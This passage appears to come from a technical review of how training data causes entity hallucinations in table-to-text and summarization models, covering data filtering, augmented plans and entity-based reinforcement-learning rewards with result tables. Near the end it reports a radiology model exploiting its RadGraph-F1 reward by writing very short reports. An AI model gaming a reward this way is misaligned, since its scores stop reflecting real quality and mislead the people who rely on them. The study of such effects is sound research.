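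*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found a similar effect in news summaries. About 150,000 training summaries in the XSum dataset mentioned an entity that was absent from the article, and about 50,000 did not. When the training set was kept the same size, using a larger share of summaries with absent entities led to higher ROUGE scores but fewer factual entities.

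If models learn to hallucinate at the same rate as their reference texts, training them on references with fewer hallucinations should lower that rate. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing table records, shortening texts and selecting training pairs.

### Removing records and cutting sentences

The experiment on records used only the first sentence of each reference, which covers 67.7% of the table on average. A growing share of the records that the sentence does not mention was then removed from the training tables, while the test tables were left complete. Removing all of them raised BART's coverage of the test tables from 75.4% to 91.9%, and PG-Net's from 69.6% to 85.7%, because a model trained only on records that the text mentions learns to mention whatever it is given.

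BART's unaligned-entity rate rose at the same time, from 0.043 to 0.063. Its texts also grew longer, so the number of unaligned entities per text doubled from 1.1 to 2.2. The references cannot explain this, because their rate stayed at 0.060. Liu and colleagues suspect that the missing records left the model with too little input, so it behaved more like a free-running language model. Matching errors could also contribute. If a reference says "Norwegian" and the table has "Norway", the rules treat the record as uncovered and remove it, which trains the model to guess the nationality.

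In the other experiment, they left the input tables unchanged and cut each reference to its first three, two or one sentences. The table shows some of the results.

| Sentences kept | Coverage, references | Coverage, BART | R_hallu, BART | Tokens per BART text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | 98.3% | 0.099 | 81.6 |
| Two | 82.8% | 89.6% | 0.067 | 40.9 |
| One | 67.7% | 75.4% | 0.043 | 25.5 |

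Shortening the references helps because later sentences contain more unsupported names. The published averages imply about 0.06 unaligned entities per token in the first sentence of a reference, 0.11 in the second and third, and 0.12 after that. But the later sentences also contain supported facts, and a model trained without them learns to omit those facts. Trained on one-sentence references, BART omitted about a quarter of the records.

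Combining the two changes works slightly better than cutting to two sentences. With one-sentence references and no uncovered records, BART had higher coverage (91.9% against 89.6%) and a slightly lower hallucination rate (0.063 against 0.067).

These experiments are better evidence than the matching rates of the three models, because Liu and colleagues changed the training data and the output changed accordingly. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of unsupported names. The first sentence of a biography mostly gives dates, nationality and occupation, which tables usually contain. A model trained to write only that sentence would probably hallucinate less even if it hadn't learned to stick to the table.

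### Selecting the cleanest pairs

Liu and colleagues also ranked the 250,186 training pairs by the number of unaligned entities per token in the reference. They trained BART on the cleanest 1%, 5% and 10%, and on random samples of the same sizes.

| Training pairs | BLEU | PARENT | P_cover | R_hallu | Tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.16 | 52.54 | 98.3% | 0.099 | 81.6 |
| Random 10% | 26.84 | 52.73 | 98.6% | 0.096 | 62.2 |
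| Cleanest 10% | 12.52 | 59.63 | 99.2% | 0.020 | 56.7 |
| Random 5% | 26.76 | 52.46 | 98.4% | 0.094 | 61.7 |
| Cleanest 5% | 11.80 | 59.25 | 98.9% | 0.018 | 46.7 |
| Random 1% | 11.15 | 51.87 | 88.7% | 0.087 | 50.1 |
| Cleanest 1% | 7.40 | 49.66 | 90.3% | 0.015 | 32.1 |

Training on the cleanest 5% of pairs, about 12,500, gave a PARENT score 6.7 points higher than training on the full set. PARENT compares a text with both the table and the reference. A random 5% did about as well as the full set, so the gain came from which pairs were chosen, not from using fewer. Selection also kept coverage high, which cutting the references did not. At 1%, however, the selected pairs gave a lower PARENT score than random ones, so the pool must be large enough to leave several thousand pairs after selection.

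BLEU fell from 31.2 to 11.8, mostly because the texts were shorter. When a system's texts are shorter than the references, BLEU multiplies the score by

e^(1 − reference length / text length)

If the test references average 88.3 tokens, as the training references do, this factor is 0.92 for BART trained on all the data and 0.41 for BART trained on the cleanest 5%. Length alone would have cut BART's score from 31.2 to about 14. The remaining drop is small, and at least part of it must come from leaving out unsupported names that appear in the references.

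The ranking can select pairs for the wrong reasons. A short reference can rank well simply because it has less room for additions. A reference also ranks well if the recogniser missed its invented names, or if its inventions are ordinary words such as "surgeon". A faithful reference that uses "American" where the table has "United States" ranks worse than one that copies the table's wording.

### Augmented plans

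Selection discards most of the data. The method that Liu and colleagues call augmented plans keeps all of it and changes the input instead:

1. For each training pair, list the table records in the order in which the reference mentions them, with a separator between sentences. This list is the plan.
2. Add the reference's unaligned entities to the plan.
3. Train a text generator to write the reference from the table and this augmented plan.
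4. Train a separate planner to write an ordinary plan from the table alone. It can output only separators and attribute names from the table, and a program fills in the values.
5. At test time, delete empty sentences and repeated records from the planner's output. Give the result to the generator with the table, and add no other entities.

The reference for the footballer Silvi Jan mentions her retirement in 2007 and her return in January 2009, neither of which is in her table. A generator given only the table has to learn to produce dates that are not in its input. The augmented plan includes both dates, so the generator can learn to copy them. At test time there are no extra dates to copy, and it should write only about the records. Every recognised entity in the training references has a match in the augmented input, so the training set's unaligned-entity rate is zero by construction.

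In the next table, a "reference plan" is a plan taken from the test reference, which a real system would not have. All the generators also receive the input table.

| Generator | Plan at test time | PARENT | P_cover | R_hallu | Tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | None | 52.54 | 98.3% | 0.099 | 81.6 |
| With plans | Planner's | 54.81 | 99.7% | 0.053 | 53.2 |
| With augmented plans | Planner's | 56.75 | 99.7% | 0.006 | 39.7 |
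| With plans | Reference plan | 54.25 | 97.8% | 0.097 | 81.6 |
| With augmented plans | Reference plan | 57.84 | 98.0% | 0.029 | 60.6 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, since both generators received the same plans at test time and differed only in whether they had seen the extra entities in training. Seeing them cut the rate by 70%, from 0.097 to 0.029. Ordinary plans alone did not lower the rate, since 0.097 is practically BART's own rate. With the planner's output, they improved it to 0.053, probably because of the clean-up. Reference plans can include a sentence with no records, which a generator can fill only by repeating or inventing something.

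The generator learned to take names from its input. When Liu and colleagues also supplied the unaligned entities from the test references, its BLEU score rose from 29.1 to 53.3.

*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies a related idea to news summarization. A model first lists the entities its summary will mention, and a program deletes the unsupported ones before the model writes the summary. This lowered ROUGE-1 from 47.8 to 44.9 on XSum, whose references contain many unsupported names, but made almost no difference on CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset.

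Augmented plans help most when there is little training data:

| Training pairs | PARENT, BART | PARENT, augmented plans | R_hallu, BART | R_hallu, augmented plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 47.3 | 52.4 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| 2,500 | 51.7 | 54.1 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| All | 52.5 | 56.8 | 0.099 | 0.006 |

With 500 training pairs, the method matches the PARENT score of BART trained on all 250,186 pairs. It is worse overall, since it covers 88.4% of the records and the fully trained BART covers 98.3%. BART trained on the same 500 pairs covers 82.5%. Ordinary plans raise this to 88.6%, so the gain in coverage comes from the planning rather than the added entities.

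### Scoring a model with the measure that trained it

Liu and colleagues used the same recogniser and matching rules to rank the training pairs, build the augmented plans and score the results. A model can therefore improve its score by avoiding whatever the rules flag, even when the flagged text is correct, and can keep making errors that the rules miss.

The augmented model may score lower partly because it avoids correct words that the measure wrongly flags, but this effect is probably minor. If a reference says "American", the rules may treat the word as an unaligned entity and add it to the plan, so the generator learns to write it only when the plan includes it. Consistent with this, the augmented model called Tom J. Murray a "United States Democratic Party (United States) politician". But false alarms were rare in the earlier human check, so removing them could explain only a small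 part of the fall from 0.099 to 0.006.

The remaining faults matter more. The recogniser doesn't mark occupations, so an invented one never enters the plan, and the generator still learns to invent them. Such faults help explain why the improvement over BART was smaller when annotators marked hallucinated words (61%) than when it was calculated with the measure (94%).

That human check covers only four systems, none of them trained on selected pairs. The straight line through those four would predict about 10% hallucinated words for the model trained on the cleanest 5% of pairs, half of BART's 20.9%. This is little more than a guess, because selection may leave different errors behind.

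PARENT is a partly independent check. It uses neither the recogniser nor the matching rules but, like the entity measure, it rewards copying the table's wording. It ranks the model trained without tables, which learned to write texts from lists of entities alone, last of the four, at 43.0. Yet annotators found fewer hallucinated words in that model's texts than in those of BART or the version with ordinary plans. So the 6.7-point gain from selection is encouraging but can't replace human marking. PARENT is also the only outside check on the few-shot results, and the experiments with removed records and shortened references have none.

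### Filtering and rewards since 2024

Recent studies of training with entity matching mostly concern summaries and reports rather than tables. Flores and Cohan fine-tuned BART on five text summarisation and simplification datasets, both before and after deleting every reference sentence with an entity absent from the source. The entity rate below is the share of outputs with at least one unsupported entity. QuestEval is a score based on generating and answering questions.

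| Dataset | Entity rate | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% → 42.1% | 0.546 → 0.470 | 44.7 → 33.7 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% → 7.0% | 0.588 → 0.622 | 45.7 → 47.5 |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% → 12.8% | 0.706 → 0.703 | 86.0 → 81.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% → 32.0% | 0.592 → 0.591 | 29.9 → 34.5 |
| XSum | 76.9% → 70.0% | 0.465 → 0.466 | 35.2 → 34.9 |

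The entity rate fell on every dataset, but QuestEval improved clearly on only one and got worse on Cochrane. The scores come from single runs, and this version of QuestEval also uses the references, so it may penalise a model for no longer adding unsupported dates. Still, QuestEval does not confirm most of the apparent gain. Deleting whole training examples was riskier. It left only 245 of Cochrane's 3,568 examples and raised the entity rate on ASSET to 22.3%.

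In *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, Song, Park and colleagues (2024) retested the entity filter that Nan and colleagues proposed in 2021. On XSum, filtering raised QuestEval only from 32.9 to 33.5 (on a scale of 100) and lowered ROUGE-L from 36.4 to 34.9. They also replaced one name throughout each article with another and measured how much QuestEval dropped. In one typical setting, the drop was 2.4 points without filtering and 1.9 with it, so the filtered model relied somewhat more on the article and less on what it had learned in training.

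Entity matching can also supply a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) rewards search agents for mentioning the right entities. It uses exact string matching because this takes almost no compute and is harder to exploit with plausible text than a language-model judge. The program searches for the entities only in the agent's reasoning. When it also searched the retrieved pages, many failed attempts scored well because the pages contained the right names.

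In *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025) trained meeting summarisation models using an entity score as the reward. They report that the score became higher and steadier, with no loss of fluency or informativeness, but their main test used the same score as the training. In one example, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.52 after the summary stopped mentioning IBM, which the transcript did not support.

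Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) independently evaluated the same team's systems in *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*. On project meetings, the systems' minutes averaged between 36 and 78 words, while the human minutes averaged 429. GPT-4 rated the systems' coverage of the main topics at 1.0 to 1.1 out of 5. On shorter European Parliament sessions, the best system scored 3.0. The reward may not have caused these results, because the organisers did not test the same models without it, and small summarisers tend to write briefly anyway. GPT-4's ratings also correlated at only 0.17 with earlier human ratings of coverage. The project transcripts were also poorly suited to an entity reward, because they contain numbered codes in place of the names of people, organisations and places.

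Chest X-ray reports provide stronger evidence that a reward can cause short texts. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) compares four rewards for training the same model. One of them, RadGraph-F1, measures how many clinical entities and relations a generated report shares with the reference. Training on it improved only that score and produced very short reports, which the researchers regard as a sign that the model was exploiting the reward. A reward that combined RadGraph-F1 with two other scores improved every reported measure, including one that was not part of the reward.
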